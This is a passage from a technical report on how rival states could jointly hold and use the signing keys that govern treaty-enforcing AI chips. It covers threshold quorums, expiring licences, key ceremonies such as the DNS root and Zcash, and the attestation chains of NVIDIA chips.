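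In the key generation described earlier, for example, B's secret number was 11. B could split it into 4 and 7, give the 4 to N and the 7 to an ally, and keep a copy of the 11. N and the ally could then act for B together, but neither could do so alone. A might delegate nothing. The arrangement would appeal to a suspicious government because it can be overridden only if it has chosen to delegate. That choice would be hard to reverse, though, because the government could never be sure that N and the ally had destroyed their pieces.

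### Different decisions, different quorums

How much a veto hurts depends on what happens when nobody signs, and that varies from one decision to the next.

Suppose A and B adopt *k* = 4 for everything. B's engineers extract the device key from one chip and use it to send false reports. A finds out and asks for a revocation, a signed notice that nobody should accept that chip's certificate any longer. The notice needs B's signature, and B refuses. Meanwhile, A refuses to certify replacements for 500 of B's broken chips. Someone then discovers a flaw in the firmware, and whichever side has learned to exploit it refuses to sign the repair.

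With *k* = 3 for everything, N can break all these deadlocks. But A and N can also install new firmware on every chip in B's data centre, including firmware with a shutdown command.

No single quorum size suits every decision, so the two states would do better to set it for each decision by comparing the harm from a wrongful signature with the harm from a wrongful refusal.

| Decision | Harm from a wrongful signature | Harm from a wrongful refusal | Plausible rule |
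|---|---|---|---|
| Certify a new chip | A nonexistent chip "reports" a violation | Working replacements go unrecognised | 3 of 5 |
| Revoke a chip's certificate | Honest reports lose their standing | A stolen device key keeps passing checks | 3 of 5 |
| Install new firmware | Spyware or a shutdown command in every chip | Known flaws stay open | 4 of 5 |
| Change who signs, or how many | One rival loses its say in everything | The committee cannot adapt | 4 of 5 or more |

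Certificates are numerous and routine, so a party with a veto over them could easily use it for harassment. With a quorum of three of five, B is protected against an invented chip because N would have to lie knowingly to certify it, provided that N signs only for chips its own staff have examined. The same quorum for revocation stops B from blocking the revocation of a chip it has subverted, and stops A from revoking uncompromised chips by itself. A can disbelieve a chip without anyone's permission, since A's own computer checks the reports. But A needs the revocation to persuade other states, so it must convince N, possibly with evidence that its intelligence services would rather keep secret.

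Firmware justifies the stricter rule because one bad release reaches all 10,000 chips at once. An unrepaired flaw is also serious, but both sides know about it and can compensate by inspecting more closely.

A threshold key has only one value of *k*, so different quorums require different keys, and the chip must accept each key only for its intended purpose. If the same key signed both certificates and firmware, any three shares that were enough to certify a chip would also be enough to reprogram it.

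The most detailed proposals of this kind come from a series of reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. In a flexHEG device, an AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors its work and can enforce rules, for example by refusing to continue a training run above a certain size. In *Part II* of the series, Petrie and Aarne (2025) give a short program the processor would use to check a firmware update. The program hashes the new firmware, goes through the attached signatures, ignores unknown signers and duplicates, and accepts the update once it has counted *k* valid signatures. It therefore relies on separate signatures rather than a threshold signature. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an update to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust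 a parameter within a fixed range.

They also let an update change who may approve later updates and how many approvals those need. The rule for such changes has to be at least as strict as the strictest rule it can alter. If three shares were enough to edit the list of signers, A and N could remove B and then install any firmware they liked.

### Switching a chip off

The table omits disabling a chip because a signed order can't do it reliably. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the owner of a device controls what information reaches it and can block any signal to stop. They conclude that the only reliable off-switch is a licence that expires, so the chip stops unless somebody renews the licence.

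Disabling a chip then means refusing to sign, which reverses the effect of the quorum. If a licence takes *k* of *n* shares, the holders of any *n* − *k* + 1 shares can switch the chip off by withholding them. With the five shares and *k* = 4, two are enough, so A alone could idle B's data centre. With *k* = 3, A would need N's help. With *k* = 2, B could license its own chips indefinitely, and no one else could switch them off.

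Petrie and colleagues mention licences that any one of a set of governments can sign, as well as licences that need a majority or all of them. The any-one rule is the safest against abuse, because a device is disabled only if every government in the set refuses to sign. But if B belongs to the set, its own chips cannot be disabled unless B also refuses. Such a licence could still stop a private company or a smuggler that no government wanted to help.

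Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe another use for licences in *Part III* of the series. A government could evade a treaty by claiming that some of its chips have gone missing. If it can show that nobody has licensed those chips, the other parties have less reason to fear that the chips are running in secret. But it is harder to prove that a party has not signed a licence than to prove that it has. Aarne and Petrie think this would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the party's private key.

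### Updates that expire

Aarne and Petrie describe a simple arrangement for a treaty under which flexHEG devices enforce a common set of rules, delivered as firmware:

1. A small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, have their public keys built into each device during assembly.
2. All of them must sign each new version of the rules.
3. Each version has a limited lifetime, perhaps three months, which the device measures with its own clock. When that time runs out, the device locks unless it has received something newer.
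4. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current one.

Every approver can veto new rules, so that the rules reflect real agreement about the risks. But this means the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. A larger group is likely to include a more risk-tolerant approver and to act more slowly. Smaller states could form a bloc that acts as a single approver.

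Aarne and Petrie also consider letting any *k* of *n* votes adopt new rules. States could then combine their votes against another state, for example by throttling a type of chip that only that state uses, so Aarne and Petrie expect major states to negotiate for a veto anyway. They say a veto requires *n* − *k* votes, but it requires *n* − *k* + 1. With five votes and *k* = 4, a state with one vote cannot block a rule that the other four votes support.

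Licences have limited lifetimes because the owner of a device may not want the latest rules. If installing them were voluntary, B could wait until A had installed a stricter version and then be the only one able to do what it forbids. Petrie and Aarne would enforce updates with licences that specify a minimum version number. The chip would stop if it had gone too long without a licence or if its firmware was older than the licence allowed. The data centre would not need an internet connection, because a licence can arrive by any route, including a one-way link that lets nothing out. With a three-month licence, B could still ignore a new rule for up to three months, but weekly licences would burden every operator. Aarne and Petrie would start with short lifetimes, such as one month, so that repairs for early bugs spread quickly.

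Expiry greatly increases the value of a veto. An approver that refuses to sign would otherwise only preserve the existing rules, but with expiry its refusal eventually shuts down every device, so it can demand concessions for its signature. Extensions are meant to remove that leverage, but they can be abused.

Suppose one approver's signature is enough for an extension. On 1 March, A and B both sign a stricter version of the rules. On 2 March, B secretly extends the old version and installs the extension in a few of its data centres, where the devices cannot detect that a newer version exists. B can keep extending the old version indefinitely.

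Aarne and Petrie offer three partial remedies:

- **More signatures.** Extensions could require a larger fraction of the approvers. But with three approvers and a majority rule, any two of them can withhold an extension and make demands of the third.
- **Attestation.** The devices could report which version they run and refuse to go back to an older one. A state could still claim that the chips in its secret data centre were lost in transit.
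- **Serial numbers.** Each approver could keep its signing key in a guarantee processor that numbers or dates everything it signs, remembers what it has signed, and refuses to sign two documents whose lifetimes conflict.

Serial numbers are the most direct answer to secret double signing, but Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. Using them also gives up one of the main attractions of joint signing for rivals, that neither has to trust the other's signing computer. A would have to be confident that B's guarantee processor kept count and that B had no second copy of the key outside it. Both states would again have to authenticate devices in a rival's building, though only a handful of signing devices instead of 10,000 AI chips.

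### The approver that has freed its own chips

Aarne and Petrie raise a more serious objection to expiring rules. Suppose B discovers a way to disable the guarantee processors in its own chips, tells nobody, and refuses to sign the next update. Three months later everyone else's chips lock while B's keep running, so the treaty would have turned a modest technical advantage into a monopoly.

Their main reply is that if a majority can extend the current version, B alone cannot make the others' chips expire. With the five shares, A and N can keep the existing rules in force for as long as B obstructs.

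That reply works only with a third party. If A and B are the only approvers and an extension needs both signatures, B can let A's chips expire by withholding its signature. If it needs only one, either state can secretly keep the old rules for itself. Even with N on the committee, an extension only preserves the current version. A's chips would still be subject to rules that no longer constrained B's, and A would need B's signature to relax those rules or repair the flaw. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge this danger and think the mere possibility of it could make enforced rules unacceptable to many key states.

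Another reply is to let a device whose rules have expired fall back on a permanent "baseline" that still allows harmless work, such as anything on a small cluster or running a model that the approvers have already declared safe. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. If it covered most uses outside research and development, letting the rules expire would be much less of a threat, and the treaty might not need extensions. But they expect that a baseline would be very hard to build into early devices, and that major states would refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely. They add that the approvers could not force anyone to repair a security hole in the baseline, since it is meant to be beyond their control.

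One could also welcome the veto on the grounds that AI development could affect everybody, so perhaps it should continue only while all the major states consent. Aarne and Petrie think this would be easier to accept if the veto covered only chips used for research and development, and chips that run finished models had a separate baseline. That may address the complaint about paralysis, but not the one about freed chips, because B would still be stopping A's research while continuing its own.

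Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to judge when a state would gain by cheating. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, victory in an unrestricted AI race a value of 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe a value of 0. If the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning, assuming no catastrophe, exceeds 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 per cent. When the chips only report what they do, a state that catches its rival cheating can abandon the limits at once, which keeps the cheater's odds closer to even. When the chips enforce the rules, the victim may first have to find out how to remove the limits from its own chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, as long as verification is enough to address the risks. The numbers are illustrative, and they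 acknowledge that the result is sensitive to the value of victory. If victory is worth 2, the threshold drops to about 56 per cent.

### Lost shares

A veto can be accidental. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), an academic society of cryptographers, held an electronic vote to elect three directors and four officers. The IACR (2025) scheduled voting for 13 October to 14 November on Helios, a system that encrypts ballots. The three members of the election committee acted as trustees. Each held part of the key material, and all three were needed to decrypt the result.

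One of the three trustees lost his private key. In a statement of 21 November, the IACR (2025) called the loss irretrievable and "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two trustees had supplied their parts of the decryption, but nobody could compute the third, so the association annulled the election and began a new one the same day. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* and heise online's *WTF* both name the trustee as Moti Yung, a well-known cryptographer. He resigned and Michel Abdalla replaced him.

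The IACR had required all three trustees so that no two of them could collude to read individual votes or learn the result. According to heise online, the association evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking itself out. It later announced that it would require only two of the three trustees and give them a written procedure to follow. Under the new rule, two trustees can count the votes if the third loses a key, but they could also collude to read individual votes.

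Suppose each of three trustees has a 2 per cent chance of losing their key and a separate 2 per cent chance of having it stolen.

| Rule | Chance that losses prevent use of the key | Chance that a thief can use the key |
|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 5.9 per cent | 0.0008 per cent |
| Two of three | 0.12 per cent | 0.12 per cent |

Requiring two of three shares instead of all three makes a lock-out about fifty times less likely and a successful theft about 150 times more likely. For an election among colleagues, that trade-off is easily worth it. Rival states would probably put the chance of theft much higher than the chance of loss, since each has an intelligence service that would want the other's shares.

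Losing a signing share does less damage to past work than losing a decryption key, because certificates and firmware that the committee has already signed remain valid. But it may do more damage to future work, because a treaty body whose root key is fixed in the silicon of 10,000 chips cannot simply start again with new keys, as the IACR could when it lost its election. The IACR also had no reason to doubt its trustee, whereas no one can tell whether a state has really lost its share or only says so. A government in B's position could therefore veto signatures by claiming to have lost its share, without ever having to give a reason.

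With five shares and *k* = 4, the committee can still sign after losing any one share. If A loses one of its two, signing requires A's other share, both of B's shares and N's share. N's consent was not needed before, but N now has a veto until the others replace the missing share. A could avoid this by keeping backups of its shares in separate vaults, but a thief would then have more places to steal them from.

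### Stolen shares and new keys

Theft is harder to deal with than loss, because the victim still has the share and may never notice. If A suspects a theft, it can ask the committee to refresh the shares, which makes the stolen one useless. But B would learn from the request that A suspects something, and B may be the thief. The two states can avoid this by refreshing on a fixed schedule, say every month, so that nobody has to give a reason for a refresh.

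If a thief may already hold a full quorum of shares, refreshing the shares comes too late, and the committee needs a new key pair. The usual method is to sign a certificate for the new key with the old one, but this fails because the thief can do the same for a key of its own. Devices would then receive two new keys with equally valid certificates. The committee could guard against this by building the public key of a reserve pair into every device from the beginning and keeping the shares of the reserve private key apart from those of the main one. It would use the reserve key only to name a replacement for the main key.

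The quorum for the reserve key involves the same trade-off between forging and blocking. If replacing a compromised key takes both rivals, the one that stole it will refuse. If A and N can replace it without B, they can also invent a theft and give control to a committee that excludes B. Because the reserve key gives its holders so much power, most governments would presumably insist on a veto over it and accept that they might have to visit the devices in person after a theft.

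### Leaving the treaty

Arms control treaties commonly let a party withdraw after giving notice, but a party that leaves takes its shares with it. With *k* = 4, B's departure leaves A and N one share short, so they can neither sign anything nor replace B on the committee. With *k* = 3, A and N can keep signing, but they have to decide whether they still trust certificates that B helped to sign.

If the chips only report what they do, B can withdraw by no longer sending reports, and its chips will keep working. If the chips need licences or fresh rules to run, B may be formally free to leave but unable to use its data centre afterwards. Aarne and Petrie consider this a main advantage of enforced rules, since no state can abandon the agreement suddenly. A state that makes its own chips could still leave gradually by producing new ones without guarantee processors, but the others would have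 time to react.

That way out is open to A, whose firm designs the chips, but not to B if B cannot make comparable chips. The same rule would therefore let A leave within a few years but bind B for as long as its hardware lasted, and B would be wise to consider this before signing. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could distribute the supply chain so that none of them could make chips independently. Both would then be equally bound, though a state that values its freedom to leave might consider that a bad deal.

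Petrie and colleagues describe a gentler method called binding commitments. Each state sets its own devices to obey agreed rules for a fixed period and cannot undo the setting before the period ends. The devices can prove to the other side that the commitment is in place. Both states promise to renew well before the period ends, so a state that plans to leave reveals this by failing to renew while its chips are still bound. With one-year commitments and renewal due three months early, A would have three months' warning of B's departure, and B would not need A's signature to leave.

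## Key ceremonies and what witnesses can check

The firmware quorum gives B no effective veto over signatures if A has its own copy of the key, which an agent of A could make while technicians are generating the key. Organisations with important keys try to prevent such copying with a key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure for generating or using a key.

A key-creation ceremony has to show that the key is random, that no usable copy has escaped, and that nobody can use the key later unless the agreed people take part. The key is usually kept in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores a private key and signs with it without releasing it. Witnesses can watch the HSM and everyone who touches it, but they can't see the key, so they have to trust the HSM for part of each claim.

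| Claim | What witnesses see | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The key is random | An official takes an HSM from a sealed bag and enters the agreed command | Nobody, including the HSM's maker, can predict its random numbers |
| No usable copy has escaped | Everything that people carry into or out of the room | The HSM releases the key only in encrypted form and hides nothing in its output |
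| Later use needs the agreed people | The HSM starts when enough people insert their cards and refuses when too few do | No other card or command would start it |

The refusal in the last row is only a functional test, and it would not detect a hidden switch. Witnesses can be much surer which public key the ceremony produced. They write down the key's hash and later compare it with the hash of the key the organisers publish, so nobody can swap the key afterwards without being noticed.

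### The root key of the domain name system

The best-known ceremony protects the root key of the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Since 2010 a chain of signatures starting from this key has let computers check that nobody altered a directory entry on its way to them. Public Technical Identifiers, an affiliate of the American non-profit ICANN, operates the key and publishes its rules under the name IANA. It uses the root key only to certify working keys that belong to Verisign, an American company, which uses them to sign the top level of the directory.

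Ceremonies take place four times a year, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, according to LACNIC's *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root*, a departing participant's farewell. Each normally covers three months of working keys. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists the first ceremony on 16 June 2010, when participants generated the original root key in Culpeper. They installed a copy in El Segundo the following month.

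At least seven people in four roles have to take part under IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025). Three of them are Crypto Officers, whom the operator chooses from the internet's technical community and who may not be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. A signing goes roughly as follows:

1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together. Neither may enter alone.
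2. Two safe controllers open one safe each. One safe holds the HSMs and a laptop, and the other holds a set of deposit boxes.
3. Three of the site's seven Crypto Officers open their boxes and take out smart cards. Each box needs two metal keys, as APNIC's *DNS security and key ceremonies* (2021) explains, one from IANA and one that the Crypto Officer keeps between ceremonies.
4. The administrator starts the laptop from a DVD, which nobody can rewrite, and connects the HSM. The three cards activate it.
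5. A program on the laptop reads Verisign's request from a USB stick, validates it and displays the keys and dates that the HSM is about to sign, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).
6. The HSM signs. The staff shut it down, and the equipment and cards go back into sealed, numbered bags.

Much of a witness's work is dull checking. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a community representative describes checking that the bags are intact, that seals and serial numbers match, and that everyone follows the procedure. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN for all the cards to 11223344, so the PIN is not secret. The protection depends instead on who holds the metal keys and whether a bag shows signs of opening.

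The procedure has staff carry encrypted backups of the root key between the two sites on smart cards or backup HSMs. Another seven outsiders each keep a share of the key that protects the backups, and any five can restore that key after a disaster. They must prove once a year that they still have their shares. If the staff lose track of a single backup while distributing a new root key, IANA requires them to treat the new key as compromised and never use it. This is a good rule for rivals because a new key is easy to discard before anyone depends on it.

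Cameras record access to the facility, and staff review the logs after every ceremony and keep them for more than ten years. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* makes the scripts, logs and photographs public. An outside firm audits the operation every year, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Document Management Procedure* (2025).

The three-of-seven rule differs from the threshold signatures described earlier because the cards only unlock the HSM, and every operational HSM contains the whole root key. An HSM manufacturer that had built in a secret way to extract the key could do so without any of the seven people.

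IANA puts the chance of finding a full set of colluders below one in a million, if each trusted person has a 5 per cent chance of being dishonest. A rough calculation supports this. The chance that at least three of seven Crypto Officers are dishonest is about 0.0038. If either of two people can fill each of the other four positions, the chance that every position has at least one dishonest candidate is 0.0975⁴. Multiplying the two figures gives about 1 in 3 million.

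The estimate assumes that people become corrupt independently. IANA requires outsiders only as Crypto Officers and recovery share holders, so a government that could compel the operator's staff might control the other four positions at once. The chance would then be 0.0038, or about 1 in 270, even if the government had no influence over the outsiders. Both sites are also in the United States. The internet's engineers may accept that, but a US rival would not accept it for a treaty key.

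### Stuck safes, new HSMs and a new root key

In February 2020 the staff in El Segundo could not open one of the safes. The Register reported that the ceremony had to wait while a locksmith drilled the lock. The pandemic then kept the Crypto Officers at home, and some of them sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN's staff. To reduce the number of meetings, the operator signed nine months of working keys in April 2020 and another nine in February 2021. These decisions were sensible and made openly, but they left the operator holding more of what signing requires. Two rivals would need to agree beforehand on what happens when a delegation cannot travel, because either might exploit an emergency.

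HSMs also wear out or lose their makers' support. The operator generated a new root key, KSK-2023, in April 2023 but never put it into service. Slides shown at NOG.FI, a forum of Finnish network operators, say this was because the HSMs were reaching end of life. *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025) reports that the maker of the Keyper model was ending support for it, and that Verisign was moving its own signing key to HSMs from the French firm Thales. ICANN's affiliate also introduced Thales HSMs, and generated KSK-2024 in Culpeper on 26 April 2024 because, according to ICANN, the upgrade required a new key. Moving a key to another maker's device tends to be hard when the original device is built never to release the key in readable form, so a supplier's business decision can end the life of a key.

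The root key changed to KSK-2024 as planned on 11 October 2026, at 14:00 UTC, in only the second such change since 2010. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement four days later that the change was complete and that ICANN was investigating reports of some affected systems. The operator plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

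There were few known failures. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* mentions an administrator whose older Linux servers could no longer look up signed domains, which caused e-mail to pile up, and a router whose firmware contained only the old key. The new key had been public for 21 months by then. An AI chip with a root key fixed in its silicon would have the same problem as the router, but a firmware update could not fix it.

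### One honest participant

Ceremonies for cryptographic parameters can offer a stronger guarantee. Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in 2016, lets people prove that a payment is valid without revealing who paid whom. The proofs rely on public parameters computed from a secret number. Anyone who knew this number could counterfeit coins undetected, but it has no legitimate use once the parameters exist.

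Six participants therefore built up the number in turn. The method can be shown with the arithmetic used earlier for splitting keys, in which everyone works with powers of 8 and keeps the remainder after division by 103. With three participants, it might go like this:

1. The first picks 3 and publishes 8³, which leaves 100.
2. The second picks 5 and publishes 100⁵, which leaves 66.
3. The third picks 6 and publishes 66⁶, which leaves 14.

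The published 14 is 8 raised to the power 3 × 5 × 6, or 90. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work back to that exponent without all three factors. If even one participant picked a number at random and destroyed it, the secret is gone, even if the other two were spies. The real parameters are a long list of such values, each with a proof that the participant updated it correctly.

The six worked in different places on computers with no network connection. They passed data on DVDs and destroyed the machines afterwards. A ceremony for new parameters began in 2017 and had 87 participants in its first stage. Two of them flew in a small aeroplane and took random numbers from a Geiger counter beside a piece of graphite from Chernobyl.

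One honest participant is enough only if the protocol is correct. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found an error in the published method used in the 2016 ceremony. Anyone who understood the error could have used extra values in the ceremony's transcript to counterfeit coins, however carefully all six participants had destroyed their machines. The company replaced the parameters that October and disclosed the flaw in February 2019. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

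A signing key can't have the same guarantee, because its holders have to use it again. If six states each held an essential part of a signing key and one destroyed its part, nobody could sign, a failure like the IACR's lost election. A quorum smaller than six avoids that, but it lets a quorum of dishonest states forge signatures. The danger also lasts as long as the key does. A Zcash participant had to be honest and competent for a few days, after which there was nothing left to steal, whereas the holder of a root share has to stay honest and protect it from thieves for decades.

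### Random numbers that someone can predict

A key is secret only if nobody can predict the random numbers used to generate it. If the maker of an HSM can predict them, it can work out the same key at home without smuggling out a copy, and witnesses would see nothing wrong with the ceremony.

The standard example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST recommended in 2006. Its two public constants came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, without an explanation of how the agency had chosen them. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the constants could know a hidden relation between them and use it to predict the output.

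In a toy version, the generator's constants are 8 and 100, its secret state is 4, and every result is the remainder after division by 103. The generator outputs 8⁴, which is 79. It then replaces its state with 100⁴, which is 81, and outputs 8⁸¹, which is 30. With realistic numbers, an observer who sees the first output cannot work out the state. But a designer who knows that 100 is 8³ can cube 79 to get the new state, 81, because (8⁴)³ equals (8³)⁴. The designer can then compute 30 and every later output.

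The real generator used points on an elliptic curve and dropped 16 bits from each output, so an attacker would need about 65,000 guesses to recover them. No statistical test of the output would reveal the relation between the constants.

In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST advised against using the generator that month and removed it from its recommendations in April 2014. Nobody has published the relation between the constants, so the public evidence that the NSA knew it remains circumstantial. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Outside researchers established that intruders had replaced one of the generator's constants in Juniper's software, presumably with one whose relation to the other they knew.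 If the original constants did contain a back door, this change would have replaced it with the intruders' own.

While NIST recommended the generator, an HSM that used it could still receive a validation certificate under FIPS 140, the American government standard that IANA requires for the root key's HSMs. A state in B's position would see such a certificate as its rival's assessment of the rival's own equipment.

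### Mixing each side's numbers

Two states that distrust each other's random numbers can combine them. Say they need a number from 0 to 15. Each picks one, and they add the two and keep the remainder after division by 16. If A announces 11 and B wants the result to be 1, B only has to answer 6. They can prevent this by committing themselves before they reveal anything:

1. A picks 11 and B picks 6. Each also picks a long random string and publishes a hash of its number and string together. Without the string, the other side could simply hash all 16 numbers and see which one matched.
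2. Once both hashes are public, each side reveals its number and string.
3. Each side recomputes the other's hash to check it. They add 11 and 6, which gives 17 and leaves 1.

B fixed its 6 without knowing A's number. If A chose at random, its 16 possible choices lead to 16 different results, all equally likely, so one honest side is enough to make the result random. B can still refuse to reveal its number if it sees A's and dislikes the result. The witnesses would at least notice a refusal, and the script can require the ceremony to end there.

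The result is public, so this method suits decisions such as which copy of a machine the inspector takes home. The states could also hash such a result to obtain constants for a generator, and then nobody would know a hidden relation between the constants. To create a private key, they have to use distributed key generation, which combines their numbers without revealing them. In the earlier example, A, B and C contributed 2, 11 and 9, and the joint key stays unpredictable as long as at least one of those numbers is unpredictable.

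Random numbers remain a weak point every time the key signs. When A and C signed together earlier, A's partial signature was 11, computed from the random number 4, the challenge 2, the weight 10 and A's secret share. If C had predicted the 4, it could have solved 4 + 2 × 10 × *s* = 11, modulo 17, to find A's share, 8. The FROST specification guards against this by having each signer generate the number by hashing its share with fresh random data, so predicting the random data is not enough. But A still has to trust its HSM to perform this step correctly.

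### A ceremony for A and B

Suppose that A, B and the neutral party N want to create a firmware-signing key. A and B each hold two of the five shares, N holds one, and a signature needs four. With distributed key generation, the ceremony could go as follows:

1. Months beforehand, the three agree on the protocol, the script and the format of every message. Each writes its own program, and they check that all the programs give the same answers on sample data.
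2. Each buys or builds its own HSMs. Its engineers take some apart at home, and its delegation brings others, chosen at random, under its own guard. *The equipment problem returns here if a state has to buy from its rival's industry.*
3. The delegations meet on N's territory and set up in separate booths. They exchange public messages on write-once discs, and everyone keeps a copy.
4. Each delegation's HSMs generate secret numbers. The delegations publish hashes of the disguised values, then the values themselves with proofs that they know the numbers behind them. *The equipment problem returns, because an HSM may choose predictable numbers or hide a secret in what it publishes.*
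5. Each delegation sends the others their private points on encrypted discs. The recipients check the points against the published values and announce any complaint to the room.
6. Each program computes the joint public key. The delegations read its hash aloud and sign a paper that records it.
7. The holders of four shares sign a harmless test message, and every delegation checks the signature with its own software. *Each delegation has to trust its own screen to show what its HSM is signing.*
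8. The delegations seal their HSMs and take them home. The engineers who build the key into the chips compare its hash with the signed paper. *Here the states face the equipment problem again, in 10,000 chips.*

Witnesses have less to verify in this ceremony than in the one in Culpeper. Nobody has to trust an HSM to refuse to sign when too few people turn up, because three shares do not contain enough information to produce a signature. Each state also has to worry mainly about its own equipment. B has little reason to inspect A's HSMs, because faults in them endanger A's shares, and the joint key remains unpredictable as long as B's contribution was unpredictable.

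B can reduce that worry by rolling dice. A hundred rolls of a fair die provide about 258 bits of randomness, enough for a secret number of the usual size. B's HSM could still ignore the rolls, so B makes it process ten sets of them by a published formula and print the disguised value for each set. B then picks nine sets at random and recomputes their values on a computer from another maker. If all nine match, B uses the tenth. An HSM that tampered with one set would have a 1 in 10 chance of going undetected, and using more sets would lower that chance. B could also keep its two shares in HSMs from different manufacturers. A would then have to subvert both to sign alone, though with N's help it would need only one.

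Witnesses cannot check what the delegations do after the ceremony. A and N could give each other their shares, and only the quorum protects B against that.

The ceremony also works only if the chips accept a type of signature whose key the states know how to split. Otherwise, A and B would have to put the whole key in one HSM, as the DNS operator does, and that HSM would be jointly used equipment in the full sense. They could design it together, or buy twenty of the same model and choose one at random, though any backdoor the maker built into the model would be in all twenty.

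## The keys behind AI chip attestation and who holds them now

Two states can create a new key in a joint ceremony, but the AI chips already in data centres depend on keys that their makers created. The best-documented example is NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip with a "confidential computing" mode that protects a customer's data while someone else's machine processes it. A hospital that rents H100s from a cloud company might fear that the company's staff could read its patient records. Before sending any records, the hospital asks each chip for an attestation to check whether the chip is genuine and runs NVIDIA's firmware. A treaty inspector would want similar evidence to find out how the owner is using the machine.

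### One attestation from start to finish

NVIDIA leaves many of the technical details unpublished. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100 from patents, public code, an engineer's forum post and their own experiments. With A's inspectors doing the checking, it would go as follows:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device key into fuses on the chip, where only one small security processor can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the corresponding public key.
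2. When the chip starts up, it checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware and hashes the firmware. It mixes the hashes with its fused secret to make a second key pair, the attestation key, and certifies that with the device key.
3. A's computer collects a chain of five certificates, for the attestation key, the device key, the NVIDIA authority that certified the device, the chip model and the root. It discards the root certificate it received and uses its own copy, in case B has doctored the driver that supplied it.
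4. A's computer asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
5. A's computer sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip returns a report that contains this number and 64 records with hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs it all with the attestation key.
6. The report also identifies the driver and firmware versions. A's computer downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of the correct hashes for those versions, called reference values, and compares them with the report.

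NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the outcome of each check separately. A would learn, for example, whether the random number matched, why NVIDIA had revoked a certificate, and whether debugging was on. The revocation query has its own random number, so B cannot replay an old answer from before NVIDIA revoked a chip's certificate. In one version of the list, the certificates must also belong to NVIDIA's system, so a genuine chip with a certificate from anyone else would fail.

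NVIDIA says the reference values cover the chip's hardware settings, its firmware, the driver's low-level code and the chip's state during start-up and operation. They do not cover the customer's AI program, so the hashes could be the same during permitted and forbidden training. A would therefore need evidence about the program from another processor.

### The processor beside the chip

As Gu and colleagues explain, an H100 can provide confidential computing only when it works with a central processor (CPU) from a maker such as Intel or AMD. The CPU runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, an encrypted area that the server's owner cannot read. The CPU also hashes the software it loads there and signs a statement of the result. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same arrangement on NVIDIA's next generation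 of chips. Anyone checking such a server needs both the CPU's signed statement about the virtual machine and NVIDIA's report about the AI chip.

The Intel and NVIDIA certificate chains have a similar structure, and each ends at the manufacturer's own root. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how a protected program on an Intel CPU signs the statement with an attestation key certified by a provisioning key from Intel. NVIDIA's chip derives its attestation key from its firmware at start-up, and the chip itself certifies that key.

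A and B would therefore need to secure two sets of keys. If they took joint control of NVIDIA's keys and left Intel's alone, someone at Intel could still forge a statement about which program a server had run. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so a rival of the United States would find that American companies hold both sets of keys.

Intel's checking service also depends on NVIDIA's. It examines the CPU's statement itself but forwards the AI chip's evidence to NVIDIA. Intel warns that its service will return an error if NVIDIA's is unavailable. An outage at NVIDIA, or an order from its government, could stop Intel's service from giving a combined result for the CPU and AI chip.

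### Five powers in one company

NVIDIA (2026) describes where it keeps the keys for a switch tray, a unit that connects the AI chips in a rack. A central company service manages the root key. The root certifies an intermediate authority at headquarters, which certifies authorities for the manufacturing facilities, and these certify the individual devices. Certifying a new device therefore doesn't require the root key. If A and B took joint custody of a root like this one but left the authorities below it unchanged, A's firm could still certify nonexistent chips without anyone else's approval.

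The maker also decides much more than which devices are genuine. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the company both vouches for its networking devices and supplies the reference values for checking them. For the H100, it has five powers, and a dishonest holder could use each one to cheat in a different way.

| Power | What A's firm could do to B | What B could do if it held the power |
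|---|---|---|
| Placing or certifying device keys | Keep a copy of a chip's key, or certify an invented chip, and sign reports of forbidden work | Certify ordinary computers as chips that report permitted work |
| Holding the root key | Secretly set up a new certifying authority, or refuse to renew an honest one | Set up its own authority and certify as many false chips as it needs |
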